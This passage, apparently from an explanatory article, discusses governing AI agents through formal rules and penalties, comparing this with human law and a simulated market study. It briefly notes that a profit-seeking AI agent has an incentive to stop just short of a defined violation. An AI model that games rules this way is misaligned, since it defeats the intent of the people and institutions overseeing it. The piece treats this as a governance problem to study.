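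The comparison has limits. Pierucci and colleagues point out that people also follow rules out of conscience, emotion and concern for their reputation, and that AI systems may have nothing equivalent. Their institution therefore relies on formal penalties alone, so exact specification matters more. A court can leave "reasonable care" vague because most people try to take it. A program that issues fines needs a precise definition of a violation, and an agent that pursues only profit has an incentive to stop just short of it. The pace also differs, since developers can update a model within days while legislation may take years.

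Großmann wants people to keep watching what AI does to society, change the rules as it changes, and hold those who deploy agents responsible for the results. His argument is therefore not against institutions, and it is compatible with the example of human law, which legislators never finish either. But correcting human law depends heavily on people noticing when it goes wrong, and the simulated market had no customers who could complain.
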